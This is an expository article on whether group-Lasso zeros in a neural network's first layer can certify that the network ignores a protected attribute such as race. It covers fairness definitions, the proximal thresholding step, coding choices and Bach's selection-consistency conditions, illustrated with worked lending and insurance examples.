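# Can group-Lasso sparsity certify that a neural network ignores an input?

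## What does it mean for a network to ignore an input?

The group Lasso is a penalty used in training a statistical model to make whole groups of its weights exactly zero. Statisticians developed it to select the useful inputs in linear models, and researchers later applied it to neural networks. In a network, a group usually holds all the weights that connect one input to the rest of the network, so if they are all zero, the input looks disconnected. This is appealing when the input is a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as sex or race that a decision is not supposed to depend on. A lender could train a network on past loans, find that all the weights for race are zero, and show them to a regulator.

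"The network ignores race" can mean at least four things, and some of them can be true while others are false. Whether the zeros prove anything depends on which of these the regulator wants proved.

### The first layer of a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. The simplest kind, a feed-forward network, passes a list of inputs through a series of layers. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The next layer does the same with the results of the first, and so on until the last layer produces the output, such as a credit score.

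*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy credit-approval network with two inputs, the amount requested and the applicant's age, each scaled from 0 to 1. One of its first-layer units computes −0.31 × amount + 0.99 × age − 0.63, then applies ReLU. For a request of 0.5, that unit outputs about 0.11 at age 0.9 and exactly 0 at age 0.5.

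We can write the network as f(x) = g(Wx + b). Here x is the list of inputs, and W is the table of first-layer weights, with one row for each hidden unit and one column for each input. The list b holds the biases, and g applies the first ReLU and all the later layers. In the toy network, the column for age holds the 0.99 and the other first-layer unit's weight on age. The inputs reach g only through the product Wx.

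A categorical attribute such as race needs several input columns. The usual method, one-hot encoding, gives each category its own column, which is 1 for people in that category and 0 for everyone else. The columns that encode one attribute A form an input group, and W_A denotes all the first-layer weights attached to them. A group is zeroed when every entry of W_A is exactly zero, not merely small. Zeroing the weights for only one column is not enough. With four race columns, the network could still tell the other three categories apart, and it could recognize the fourth because the other three columns would all be 0.

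Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to lower a loss, which measures how badly the outputs fit the recorded outcomes, often as the average squared difference between the two. Such a loss does not discourage the use of race. If race helps predict who repaid, using it improves the fit. The group Lasso adds a penalty on the first-layer weights to the loss, so the improvement in fit has to be weighed against the penalty.

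### Four claims

One claim is that A is disconnected from the network, meaning that every weight leaving A is zero (W_A = 0). Anyone who has the weights can check this directly.

Functional independence means that changing the input group while holding all other inputs fixed never changes the network's output. In *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*, Dinh and Ho (2020) define an input as non-significant if replacing it with any real number leaves f(x) unchanged for every x in the domain. For a classifier c and an attribute with two values, *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) gives the condition as c(x, 0) = c(x, 1) for all x. When an attribute takes up several columns, the replacement has to change all of them together, from one category's code to another's.

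Whether a network ignores an input also depends on what counts as the output. Urban and colleagues call a classifier's input "unused" if changing it leaves the highest-scoring class the same. Suppose that changing the entry for sex lowers an applicant's approval score from 0.9 to 0.6, and that the network approves anyone above 0.5. Sex is then unused in this case by their definition but significant by Dinh and Ho's. The difference should matter to a bank that uses the score to set interest rates, though it might not matter to one that only approves or rejects applicants.

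If every weight in input A's group is zero, the network's output does not depend on A. The output can also be independent of A when some of those weights are nonzero, because their effects can cancel or vanish in later layers.

Statistical independence means that the output carries no information about A, so knowing someone's score doesn't help you guess their race. Fairness researchers call this demographic parity. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, defines it as independence between the prediction and the protected attribute, which for a yes-or-no decision means equal approval rates in every group. Whether it holds depends on the population as well as the network. The same network can satisfy it in one city and violate it in another if the relationship between race and income or address differs between them.

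The remaining claim is that A is irrelevant to the outcome once the other inputs are known. *GRIP2* (Zou and Tian, 2026), a method for selecting inputs with neural networks, aims to find the active inputs, meaning those the outcome still depends on given all the others. Whether an input is active depends on the borrowers and loans, not on any trained model. A network can ignore a relevant input because someone deleted the column, or use an irrelevant one because it fitted noise.

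### A score that never reads A can still reveal it

Functional and statistical independence are easy to confuse, but a simple equation shows the difference. Let X = A + U, where U is independent of A. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with a similar structure. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive driving, U, causes accidents and also makes people prefer red cars. Members of one race are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. The insurer can observe the preference for red cars, X, and the driver's race, A, but not U.

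For example, let A be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let U be uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. The score f = X does not take A as an input, so it is functionally independent of A. Yet its average is 1 when A = 0 and 2 when A = 1. A score below 1 can only belong to someone with A = 0, and a score above 2 only to someone with A = 1.

The score f = X − A uses A. If X stays at 1.5 and A changes from 0 to 1, the score falls from 1.5 to 0.5. But X − A equals U, which is independent of A by construction, so someone who sees only the score learns nothing about the driver's race.

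Ordinary training leads to these two kinds of score. Suppose the accident rate Y equals U. A least-squares fit on X alone multiplies X by the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X, which is (1/3) / (1/4 + 1/3) = 4/7 with the numbers above. The two groups have the same accident rate, but this fit predicts a rate that is higher by 4/7 on average for the second group. A least-squares fit on both inputs gives X − A, which predicts every accident rate exactly and treats the groups alike. So in this example, forcing the weight on A to zero introduces a disparity between the groups.

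That holds in this example but not in general. Kusner and colleagues also work through a case in which A affects the outcome directly, and there A affects the predictions of a model fitted on both inputs.

The example also shows that an input's relevance can depend on which other inputs are known. Race alone doesn't predict accidents here, but it does once the insurer knows X. Among drivers with X = 1.5, those with A = 0 have an accident rate of 1.5 and those with A = 1 have a rate of 0.5. A is therefore relevant given the other inputs, whichever score the insurer picks.

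| Claim | What decides it | f = X | f = X − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nonzero weight leaves A | The weights | True | False |
| Functional independence | The trained function | True | False |
| Statistical independence | The function and the population | False | True |
| A is irrelevant to Y once X is known | The population alone | False | False |

### Certificates and statistical guarantees

A certificate is a fact that a third party can check from the trained network and that proves functional independence for every possible input. Ordinary testing can't establish this because it covers only some inputs. For example, the toy credit network of Urban and colleagues approves a request for 0.5 at any age, but approves a request for 0.75 only below age 0.51. An auditor could vary the age on a thousand applications for 0.5, see no effect and wrongly conclude that the network ignores age. Urban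 and colleagues call the property they want to verify global because it covers all inputs, unlike the more familiar property of local robustness, which covers only inputs close to a given one.

A certificate is about one network, regardless of how that network was produced, the quality of the data, or any luck on the modeler's part.

Much of the theory of the group Lasso instead offers a statistical guarantee about a procedure. The central example is selection consistency, which means that the probability that a procedure keeps exactly the relevant groups tends to one as the data grow. In Dinh and Ho's version, for any small failure probability δ, there must be a sample size beyond which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure gives nonzero weights to every significant input and zero weights to all the rest. The definition requires only that such a sample size exist, so a lender with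 40,000 loan records cannot use it to check whether 40,000 is enough. Even if it is, the procedure may have selected the wrong inputs for this lender's network.

Other guarantees hold at a finite sample size but still describe averages. Zou and Tian control the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of irrelevant inputs among those the procedure selects. This does not limit how often the procedure leaves out a relevant input, which is the more worrying mistake when the input is a protected attribute.

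The two kinds of assurance can conflict. In the insurance example the true rule is Y = X − A, so both inputs are relevant, and a selection-consistent procedure would keep race with probability approaching one. A regulator who wanted race left out would get that result only if the procedure failed or somebody overruled it. But a crude procedure with no theory behind it can produce a network with W_A = 0, and those zeros show that the network ignores race just as surely as zeros from a consistent procedure would.

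### Why anyone would want a certificate

Functional independence meets a standard called fairness through unawareness. Kusner and colleagues define an algorithm as fair in this sense if it does not explicitly use any protected attribute to make decisions. Kilbertus connects the standard with disparate treatment, the American legal term for decisions based explicitly on a protected attribute, or for intentional discrimination.

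Most fairness researchers think the standard is too weak because other inputs can stand in for the missing one, and some think it is harmful. Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026) argue in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* that leaving out sensitive variables may make outcomes less equitable between subgroups, and they recommend starting from the full set of variables. *Protecting the Protected Group* has a lending example in which unawareness leaves both groups and the bank worse off. In the example, the meaning of an applicant's other attribute depends on A, so a bank that cannot see A cannot tell good borrowers from bad ones, and lending becomes too risky.

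The law still often requires unawareness. Insurers in the European Union have had to set premiums without regard to gender since December 2012, after a ruling by the Court of Justice. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act through Regulation B. One section of that regulation, *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, forbids creditors, with some exceptions, to consider race, color, religion, national origin or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction." However, a statistically sound scoring system may use age if it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them, so a lender has less need to prove that its network ignores age.

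This prohibition matters more in American lending than it did a year ago. In April 2026 the CFPB finalized a rule that ends its use of disparate impact, the statistical analysis of lending outcomes for unintended bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The change took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Lenders are now judged mostly on whether they took a protected characteristic into account, though they are also barred from designing or applying neutral criteria as proxies on purpose. A certificate that a network ignores an input would help show whether a lender took that characteristic into account, but it could not settle whether the lender used a proxy on purpose, because a network's weights are not a record of anyone's intent. The rule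 may not last, since the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn it in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them.

People without legal training ask for the same thing. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 12 participants wrote 18 criteria for a fair decision process, and 10 of these required the developers to exclude certain inputs from training. One participant wanted gender, foreign-worker status and telephone ownership left out.

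The simplest way to satisfy such a demand is to delete the column before training. In some settings, the law has in effect already removed it. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of American creditors, who have to ensure fairness without collecting data on race or sex. A certificate is useful when the column is still there. An auditor may receive a trained network with an input for sex, without being told how the developer trained it. Or a modeler may start with several hundred inputs, including protected ones, and use training to select which to drop.

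## How does the group Lasso set a whole group of weights to zero?

A lender with 300 inputs cannot in practice train a model on every subset of them and keep the best one, because there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets. The group Lasso avoids this search with a penalty that makes zero the best value for some groups of weights.

### From single weights to groups

The group Lasso extends the Lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996 for linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. The Lasso is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. It sets weights to zero individually, which is enough to disconnect an input that has only one weight. But race has several columns, and in a network each column has many weights. All of these weights must be zero to disconnect the attribute.

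Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, extended the Lasso to groups of weights in linear regression. They took the penalty from a 1999 proposal by Bakin, named it the group Lasso and gave a simple algorithm for fitting it. With J groups, training minimizes

loss + λ × (d₁‖w₁‖ + d₂‖w₂‖ + … + d_J‖w_J‖).

Here w₁ is the list of weights in the first group, and ‖w₁‖ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For example, (3, 4) has length 5. The penalty strength λ is the same for all groups, and d₁ is a fixed positive multiplier for the first group, usually the square root of the number of weights in it. If every group contains a single weight, the lengths are absolute values and the formula reduces to the Lasso.

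*Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks* (Scardapane, Comminiello and colleagues, 2016) applied this penalty throughout a network. All the weights leaving one unit form a group, and each bias forms its own group. Zeroing an input unit's group removes that input, and zeroing a hidden unit's group makes the network smaller.

Their experiments show why the grouping matters. When a network learned to recognize handwritten digits from 784 pixels with the ordinary Lasso, 91% of its first-layer weights were zero on average, including tiny weights that the researchers had rounded to zero. Yet about 658 pixels still had at least one nonzero weight. Combining the Lasso with the group Lasso raised the share of zeros only to 96%, but cut the number of connected pixels to about 582, with the same 97% accuracy. Grouping does not always remove inputs, though. On a task with 48 measurements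 from an electric motor, the combined penalty set 64% of the first-layer weights to zero but kept more than 47 of the inputs on average.

### When zero is the best value

Suppose all the weights in W_A are zero, and hold the rest of the model fixed. Let G be the gradient of the loss for this group, a list of slopes that gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight in W_A. Now move W_A a small distance t away from zero. The penalty rises by λ × d_A × t, whatever the direction. The loss falls fastest in the direction opposite to G, by about ‖G‖ × t. The move therefore pays off if ‖G‖ is greater than λ × d_A, and no small move pays off if ‖G‖ is less. So the group can stay at zero when

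‖G‖ ≤ λ × d_A.

Bach (2007), in *Consistency of the Group Lasso and Multiple Kernel Learning*, proves that in linear regression with squared error, a set of weights is optimal if and only if every zero group satisfies this condition and, for every nonzero group, the gradient has length exactly λ × d and points opposite to the group's weights.

In linear regression, G is the covariance between the group's columns and the model's errors, with the sign reversed. Race stays out of the model if the errors from fitting the other inputs are only weakly related to race.

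In the insurance example, the accident rate is exactly Y = X − A, where X is the preference for red cars and A is race. Suppose the loss is half the average squared error and both multipliers are 1. If the weight on race is zero, the best weight on X is (1/3 − λ) × 12/7, and the slope for race is a quarter of that. The slope is at most λ when λ is 0.1 or more, so the weight on race stays at zero. At λ = 0.05 the fitted rule is 0.7X − 0.5A plus a constant, and at λ = 0.1 it is 0.4X plus a constant. Race drops out even though the true rule needs it. The zero means only that using race would not improve the fit by enough to offset the penalty.

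The modeler can also change the outcome by adjusting the multipliers, since Bach's result allows any positive values. At λ = 0.05, raising the multiplier for race from 1 to 2.5 is enough to remove race from the model. A lender that wants race out of its model can therefore make the group Lasso remove it, much as if the lender had deleted the column.

The usual square-root multipliers correct for differences in group size. If an attribute is useless, each entry of its gradient is only sampling noise. The Euclidean norm of p such entries grows roughly like √p, so without the multiplier, large groups would pass the threshold by chance more often than small ones.

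A network's loss is not bowl-shaped like that of linear regression, so weights that satisfy the condition may not be the best solution. *Sparse-Input Neural Networks for High-dimensional Nonparametric Regression and Classification* (Feng and Simon, 2017) uses a training algorithm that converges to a critical point, meaning a set of weights that satisfies conditions of this kind. A better solution, if one exists, might use the input. Training from different starting weights could therefore keep race in one run and drop it in another.

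### The corner at zero

The argument depends on the penalty rising at its full rate as soon as the weights leave zero. For a group of two weights, the graph of the length ‖w‖ is a cone standing on its tip. The cone has no single slope at the tip, and the software paper *sparsegl* (2022) attributes the removal of whole groups to this property.

The squared length is flat at zero instead of having a corner, so a small enough move away from zero adds almost nothing to the penalty. Suppose the loss falls by 0.01 for each unit that a group moves from zero, and let λ be 0.6. Under the group Lasso, moving a distance t lowers the loss by 0.01t but adds a penalty of 0.6t, so the group stays at zero. The squared penalty adds only 0.6t², which is less than the drop in loss for any distance below about 0.017. The best distance is about 0.008. Squared penalties on the weights, which network researchers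 call weight decay and statisticians call ridge regression, therefore make weights small but leave them at exactly zero only if the slope of the loss there is also zero.

The group Lasso adds up the lengths of the separate groups of weights, so its penalty has a corner wherever any one group is zero. A penalty on the length of the full list of weights would have a corner only where every weight in the model is zero.

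*Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (Bach, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) describes the same effect geometrically. One can minimize the loss while keeping the penalty below a limit, instead of adding the penalty to the loss. With three weights, the first two in one group, a limit on a squared penalty confines the weights to a round ball, which favors no direction. A limit on the group Lasso penalty confines them to two cones joined at their bases. The best point often falls on a tip, where both grouped weights are zero, or on the rim, where the third weight is zero. Scardapane and colleagues point out that the limit and the penalty are equivalent only if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so for networks the picture is only an aid to intuition.

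### The proximal step

Algorithms that produce these zeros often alternate between two operations. First, an ordinary gradient step lowers the loss and moves a group's weights to some new list u. Then a proximal step accounts for the penalty by replacing u with the list w that minimizes

½‖w − u‖² + m‖w‖.

The number m is the product of the learning rate (which sets the size of the gradient step), λ, and the group's multiplier. The first term keeps w close to u, and the second shortens w.

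The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) solves this by reducing it to a problem about a single number. Among all lists of a given length r, the one closest to u points in the same direction as u. It remains to choose r by minimizing ½(r − ‖u‖)² + m × r, where r cannot be negative. The slope of this expression is r − ‖u‖ + m, which is zero at r = ‖u‖ − m. If u is shorter than m, the slope is positive for every allowed r, so the minimum is at r = 0. The result is

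w = max(0, 1 − m/‖u‖) × u,

with w = 0 when u is itself zero. The step shortens the group's weights by m, or sets them all to zero if their length is m or less.

Suppose an input has two first-layer weights, the learning rate and the multiplier are both 1, and λ = 0.6, so the threshold is 0.6. The weights (0.3, 0.4) have length 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the proximal step sets both to zero. The weights (3, 4) have length 5, so the step multiplies them by 1 − 0.6/5 = 0.88, giving (2.64, 3.52). The table compares this step with those for other penalties. The Lasso's step moves each weight separately toward zero by the threshold, and the step for a squared penalty of (m/2)‖w‖² divides every weight by 1 + m.

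| Penalty | m | (0.3, 0.4) becomes | (3, 4) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group Lasso | 0.6 | (0, 0) | (2.64, 3.52) |
| Group Lasso | 0.35 | (0.09, 0.12) | (2.79, 3.72) |
| Lasso | 0.35 | (0, 0.05) | (2.65, 3.65) |
| Squared length | 0.6 | (0.1875, 0.25) | (1.875, 2.5) |

With a threshold of 0.35, the Lasso removes the first small weight but leaves 0.05 on the second, so the attribute is still connected to the network. The group Lasso with the same threshold keeps both weights. Its advantage is therefore that it cannot set only part of a group to zero in this way, rather than that it shrinks weights more strongly.

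A group that is already at zero stays there under the same condition as before. If the learning rate is r, the gradient step moves the group from zero to −r × G, which has length r × ‖G‖. The proximal step returns it to zero if this length is at most r × λ × d. The learning rate cancels, so the condition is ‖G‖ ≤ λ × d.

If the loss no longer depends on the group, repeating the group Lasso step with m = 0.6 takes (3, 4) to exactly zero in nine steps. With the squared penalty, the length is still about 0.07 after nine steps, and further steps keep dividing it without reaching zero. *Non-linear, Sparse Dimensionality Reduction via Path Lasso Penalized Autoencoders* (Allerbo and Jörnsten, 2021) explains that ordinary gradient descent on the group Lasso does not set weights to exactly zero, because it has no proximal step.

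### Which weights belong in one group

For an attribute such as race, all of W_A should form one group. If race takes up four columns and the first hidden layer has 50 units, the penalty uses the length of the vector containing all 200 weights.

*Sparsely Grouped Input Variables for Neural Networks* (Li, Nuechterlein and colleagues, 2019) forms groups this way in a network trained to recognize splice sites, the places where a cell cuts RNA, from seven neighboring nucleotides. Each nucleotide is one of four types, so one-hot encoding gives 28 columns, which the paper puts into seven groups of four. Removing the group for the first position lowered the network's best correlation with the correct answers only from 0.669 to 0.643. The paper's multiplier for each group is the square root of the number of columns, while Scardapane and colleagues use the square root of the number of weights. For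 input groups, a change in λ offsets this difference because every column has the same number of weights.

The method of Scardapane and colleagues, applied unchanged to one-hot data, would make each column a separate group. Training could then set the weights for some race columns to zero and keep others. The information this removes depends on the coding. Many statisticians drop the column for one category, the reference, which then has zeros in all the remaining columns. Suppose the categories are P, Q, R and S, with S as the reference. If the weights for Q are all zero, the network treats Q and S alike but can still distinguish P and R from them. If R were the reference, the same zeros would merge Q with R instead. *Sparse modeling of categorial explanatory variables* (2011) makes this criticism of the ordinary Lasso, arguing that selecting columns one at a time is not really meaningful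 because the choice of reference is usually arbitrary.

Yuan and Lin add that the ordinary Lasso often keeps more variables than necessary, because one strong column is enough to keep a variable in the model. The Lasso's result can also change when the same information is written in different coordinates. For example, rotating the columns and weights together can turn the weights (0.3, 0.4) into (0.5, 0) without changing any prediction. The Lasso penalty then falls from 0.7λ to 0.5λ, while the length of the weight vector stays at 0.5.

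But not every change of coding is a rotation, and *A Note on Coding and Standardization of Categorical Variables* (Detmer and Slawski, 2018) shows that the group Lasso's fit also depends on the coding and the reference category. In one of the paper's examples, four categories contain 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the people and have weights of 1, −3, 4 and −2. The plain penalty uses the squared weights, 1, 9, 16 and 4, regardless of how many people each category contains. Multiplying each square by its category's share gives 0.5, 2.25, 2 and 0.5, which better reflect how much each category affects the predictions overall. The plain penalty therefore penalizes small categories too heavily, and it tends to perform poorly when a rare category has a strong effect. If the attribute is race, the plain penalty could remove it even though it matters a great deal for a small minority. For linear models,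 Detmer and Slawski propose centering the columns and dividing each by the square root of its category's count before fitting.

These choices affect whether a group's weights reach zero, but not what the zeros mean. Columns that combine two attributes, such as race and sex, need more care. Detmer and Slawski put such combinations in a group of their own, with a separate penalty, which suits a statistician who wants to know whether the combination adds anything. But the weights for the race group could then be zero while the combined columns still carry race into the model. Race is disconnected only if the weights for both groups are zero.

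### What happens to the groups that stay

The proximal step shortens every group, including the useful ones. In the insurance example, the correct weights are 1 on X and −1 on race, but at λ = 0.05 the fitted weights are 0.7 and −0.5. This shrinkage can reduce accuracy. *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization* (Luo and Halabi, 2023) argues that it also causes networks to keep unimportant inputs, which compensate for the shrinkage.

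They recommend penalties that level off for longer groups. One of these, the minimax concave penalty, starts out as steep as the group Lasso but becomes flat once a group's length exceeds a chosen multiple of λ. With that multiple set to 3 and λ = 0.6, the penalty is flat beyond a length of 1.8. The resulting thresholding rule still sets (0.3, 0.4) to zero, because the penalty still has a corner at zero, but it leaves (3, 4) unchanged. It shrinks (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, to (0.36, 0.48), where the group Lasso would give (0.24, 0.32).

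Another remedy is to retrain without the penalty. Allerbo and Jörnsten do this in the last stage of their method, holding the zeroed weights at zero while retraining the rest. The same approach would correct the shrinkage in a credit network without reconnecting the race input, provided that the software keeps the zeroed weights fixed.

The group Lasso also leaves the surviving groups dense. If one weight in a group is nonzero, the others usually are too. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso*, proposed adding the ordinary Lasso penalty to produce zeros inside the surviving groups as well:

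loss + λ₁ × (sum of the group lengths) + λ₂ × (sum of the absolute values of all weights).

They left out the size multipliers for simplicity. This combined penalty is the sparse group Lasso, which Scardapane and colleagues used on the digits. Feng and Simon apply it only to a network's first layer, so that each hidden unit connects to just a few inputs. They put a squared penalty on the weights in later layers.

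Its proximal step first moves each weight toward zero separately, as the Lasso does, and then shortens the whole group. With thresholds of 0.35 for single weights and 0.1 for the group, the list (0.3, 0.4) first becomes (0, 0.05), which was the Lasso's result, and then (0, 0). The list (3, 0.2) becomes (2.65, 0) and then (2.55, 0), so that input loses one of its two weights but is still connected through the other.

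## When does the group Lasso select the right groups in a linear model?

The group Lasso can set a useful input's weights to zero, as it did with race in the insurance example at λ = 0.1. It can also keep a useless input. For linear regression, Bach worked out when both mistakes disappear as the data grow. This depends mainly on how strongly the useless inputs correlate with the useful ones.

### The setting

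Bach fixes the number of groups and lets the number of records, n, grow. The records are independent draws from one population, and the data must not have extremely heavy tails. The covariance matrix of the inputs must also be invertible, so no column can be an exact linear combination of the others. One-hot coding with a column for every category violates this condition because the columns always add up to 1, so a lender would have to drop a reference category before the theorems apply. This condition is stricter than necessary. Poon and Peyré (2023) show in *Super-resolved Lasso* that when the noise is small, the group Lasso can find the right groups even if some of the relevant columns are linearly dependent, provided that the groups have more than one column.

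The outcome need not be a linear function of the inputs. Bach's target is the best linear predictor, whose weights w minimize the expected squared error over the whole population. A group is relevant if its part of w is nonzero, and J denotes the set of relevant groups. The predictor must leave some variation in the outcome unexplained.

Selection consistency means that the fit keeps exactly the groups in J, while estimation consistency means that the fitted weights approach w. *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (2016) points out that neither implies the other in general. For example, a fit that puts a weight of 0.001 on an irrelevant input is nearly perfect as an estimate, but it selects the wrong groups and leaves that input connected.

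### The strict and weak conditions

For each irrelevant group i, Bach's conditions use the number

c_i = (1/d_i) × ‖Σ_iJ Σ_JJ⁻¹ u‖.

- d_i is the group's penalty multiplier.
- Σ_iJ is the table of covariances between the columns of group i and the columns of all the relevant groups.
- Σ_JJ is the table of covariances among the relevant columns, and Σ_JJ⁻¹ is its inverse. The product Σ_iJ Σ_JJ⁻¹ contains the coefficients from a regression of group i's columns on the relevant columns.
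- u is a list with one part for each relevant group j, equal to d_j × w_j/‖w_j‖. This is the direction of the group's true weights, scaled by its multiplier.

The strict condition is that c_i is less than 1 for every irrelevant group. The weak condition allows c_i to equal 1.

We can see where this number comes from by fitting only the relevant groups. For small λ, the penalty shrinks their weights by about λ × Σ_JJ⁻¹u, so the model's errors contain a small part of the relevant inputs. An irrelevant group that correlates with those inputs also correlates with the errors, and its covariance with the errors has length about λ × d_i × c_i. By the optimality condition, the group can stay at zero only if this length is at most λ × d_i, which requires c_i ≤ 1. A weaker penalty does not help, because it reduces the covariance and the threshold by the same proportion.

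When each group has a single column, this is the irrepresentable condition for the ordinary Lasso. Zhao and Yu introduced that condition in 2006 in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*. It is called irrepresentable because the relevant inputs must not represent an irrelevant one too well.

Bach's Theorem 2 shows that if the strict condition holds and λ falls to zero more slowly than 1/√n, the group Lasso is consistent for both selection and estimation. λ has to fall to zero so that the shrinkage disappears, but it has to do so slowly because sampling noise gives even a useless group a gradient of about 1/√n, and the threshold must stay well above that.

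Theorem 3 shows that the weak condition is necessary. If any sequence of penalty strengths gives both kinds of consistency, then c_i ≤ 1 for every irrelevant group. This holds even if the modeler chooses λ after seeing the data, so it also applies to cross-validation, which chooses λ by the model's accuracy on held-out records.

The two theorems do not settle the case where c_i is exactly 1. If every group has a single column, the direction of a group's weights is just a plus or minus sign. Once the estimates are close enough to the truth, the signs are correct and stay correct, and the strict condition is necessary as well as sufficient. In a larger group, the direction can change gradually, and the penalty does change it.

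For example, suppose the only relevant group has two independent columns with variances 1 and 1/4 and true weights 0.6 and 0.8. At λ = 0.01 the penalty shrinks these weights to about 0.594 and 0.768, which turns their direction slightly toward the first column. Suppose also that an irrelevant input has c_i = 1. If it covaries only with the first column, the turn raises this value to about 1.02 and the input enters the model. If it covaries only with the second, the value falls to about 0.99 and the input stays out. So for larger groups, no single inequality on c_i can be both necessary and sufficient for selecting the right groups. Bach's Theorem 4 gives a formula that separates most cases with c_i = 1, provided that λ falls more slowly than n^(−1/4), so that sampling noise stays smaller than the small margin.

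### An irrelevant attribute that the group Lasso keeps

Suppose the outcome is Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, where X₁ and X₂ are independent. The protected attribute A has a true weight of zero but a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. All three inputs have variance 1 and form single-column groups with multipliers of 1. Then Σ_AJ is (0.6, 0.6), Σ_JJ⁻¹ changes nothing because X₁ and X₂ are independent, and u is (1, 1). The value is

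c_A = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

This is above 1, so by Theorem 3 the group Lasso cannot both select the right inputs and estimate their weights correctly, however much data the lender has.

If the model leaves A out, the penalty lowers the weights on X₁ and X₂ from 1 to 1 − λ. The errors then contain λX₁ + λX₂, and their covariance with A is 1.2λ. That exceeds the threshold of λ, so A enters the model. The table gives the group Lasso's weights with unlimited data, first with a multiplier of 1 on A and then with 1.5.

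| λ | X₁ and X₂, each (multiplier 1 on A) | A (multiplier 1) | X₁ and X₂, each (multiplier 1.5 on A) | A (multiplier 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.986 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0 |

With equal multipliers, the weight on A shrinks as λ decreases but never reaches zero while X₁ and X₂ are in the model. For λ between 0.7 and 1.2, the model uses only A, the one input that doesn't matter. A heavy penalty produces this result because A can replace both X₁ and X₂ while adding only one weight to the penalty.

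In a finite sample, noise can by chance make the group Lasso leave A out. Bach gives a formula for the probability of selecting the right groups when λ is a constant times 1/√n. In this example, the best constant gives a probability of about 41% in large samples, and more data would not raise it.

The result also depends on the true weights, which are unknown in advance. If X₂ had a weight of −1 instead of 1, the two contributions would cancel and c_A would be 0. With the original weights but correlations of 0.4 instead of 0.6, c_A would be 0.8 and the group Lasso would correctly drop A. A modeler can guard against any combination of true weights by requiring the largest value of c_i over all possible directions to be below 1. This condition is stricter, and checking it still requires knowing which groups are relevant.

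Bach tested the condition on 10,000 randomly generated problems, each with 1,000 observations and four groups of two columns. Two of the four groups were relevant. When the value was below 1, some λ almost always selected the right groups and gave weights close to the truth. As the value rose above 1, such fits became rarer, and more problems had no λ that selected the right groups.

In some problems in between, there was a λ that selected the right groups but gave poor weights. This can happen when λ settles at a positive number instead of falling to zero, because heavy shrinkage can change the direction of the larger groups' weights to a more favorable one. A modeler could then correct the weights by refitting the selected groups without the penalty. Refitting would not help in the example with A, because no value of λ selects the right groups.

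### Forced zeros

Raising the multiplier for A to 1.5 fixes the problem, as the last two columns of the table show. A's value falls to 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, and A then stays at zero for every λ. Any multiplier above 1.2 satisfies the strict condition. Bach notes that raising the multipliers on irrelevant groups and lowering the others can always restore consistency, but this requires knowing which groups are irrelevant.

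A lender can also raise the multiplier to remove an attribute that matters, as with race in the insurance example. Suppose the true rule is Y = X₁ + X₂ + 0.5A + noise. If the model leaves A out, the covariance between A and the errors is 0.14 + 1.2λ, or 0.26 at λ = 0.1. The group Lasso keeps A with a multiplier of 1.5, which sets the threshold at 0.15, but drops it with a multiplier of 3, which raises the threshold to 0.3.

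With that multiplier of 3, A's fitted weight is also zero when its true weight is zero, so an auditor who saw only the fitted weight could not tell whether the true weight was zero. The fitted zero shows that the model doesn't use A, but it is no evidence that A is irrelevant to the outcome. A lender who wanted to present it as a finding about borrowers would have to disclose the multipliers and λ, and show that the same settings would have kept A if it had mattered.

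### The adaptive group Lasso

The adaptive group Lasso chooses the multipliers from the data instead. It fits the model twice. The first fit can be ordinary least squares, with no penalty. In the second fit, the multiplier for each group is

d_j = 1/‖ŵ_j‖^γ,

where ŵ_j is the group's list of weights in the first fit and γ is a positive number, often 1. Groups with small weights in the first fit get a heavy penalty in the second, and groups with large weights get a light one. Bach extended this method to groups from Zou's adaptive Lasso of 2006, which does the same for single weights.

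In the earlier example where A has a true weight of zero, with 10,000 records and noise of variance 1, the first fit gives weights close to 1 for X₁ and X₂. The weight for A is only sampling error, typically about 0.02. With γ = 1, the multipliers are about 1, 1 and 50, and c_A falls from 1.2 to about 0.02. With a million records, the typical error would be about 0.002 and the multiplier about 500. As the data grow, the multiplier on an irrelevant group grows without limit while the multipliers on relevant groups settle at fixed values, so c_i tends to zero whatever the correlations are.

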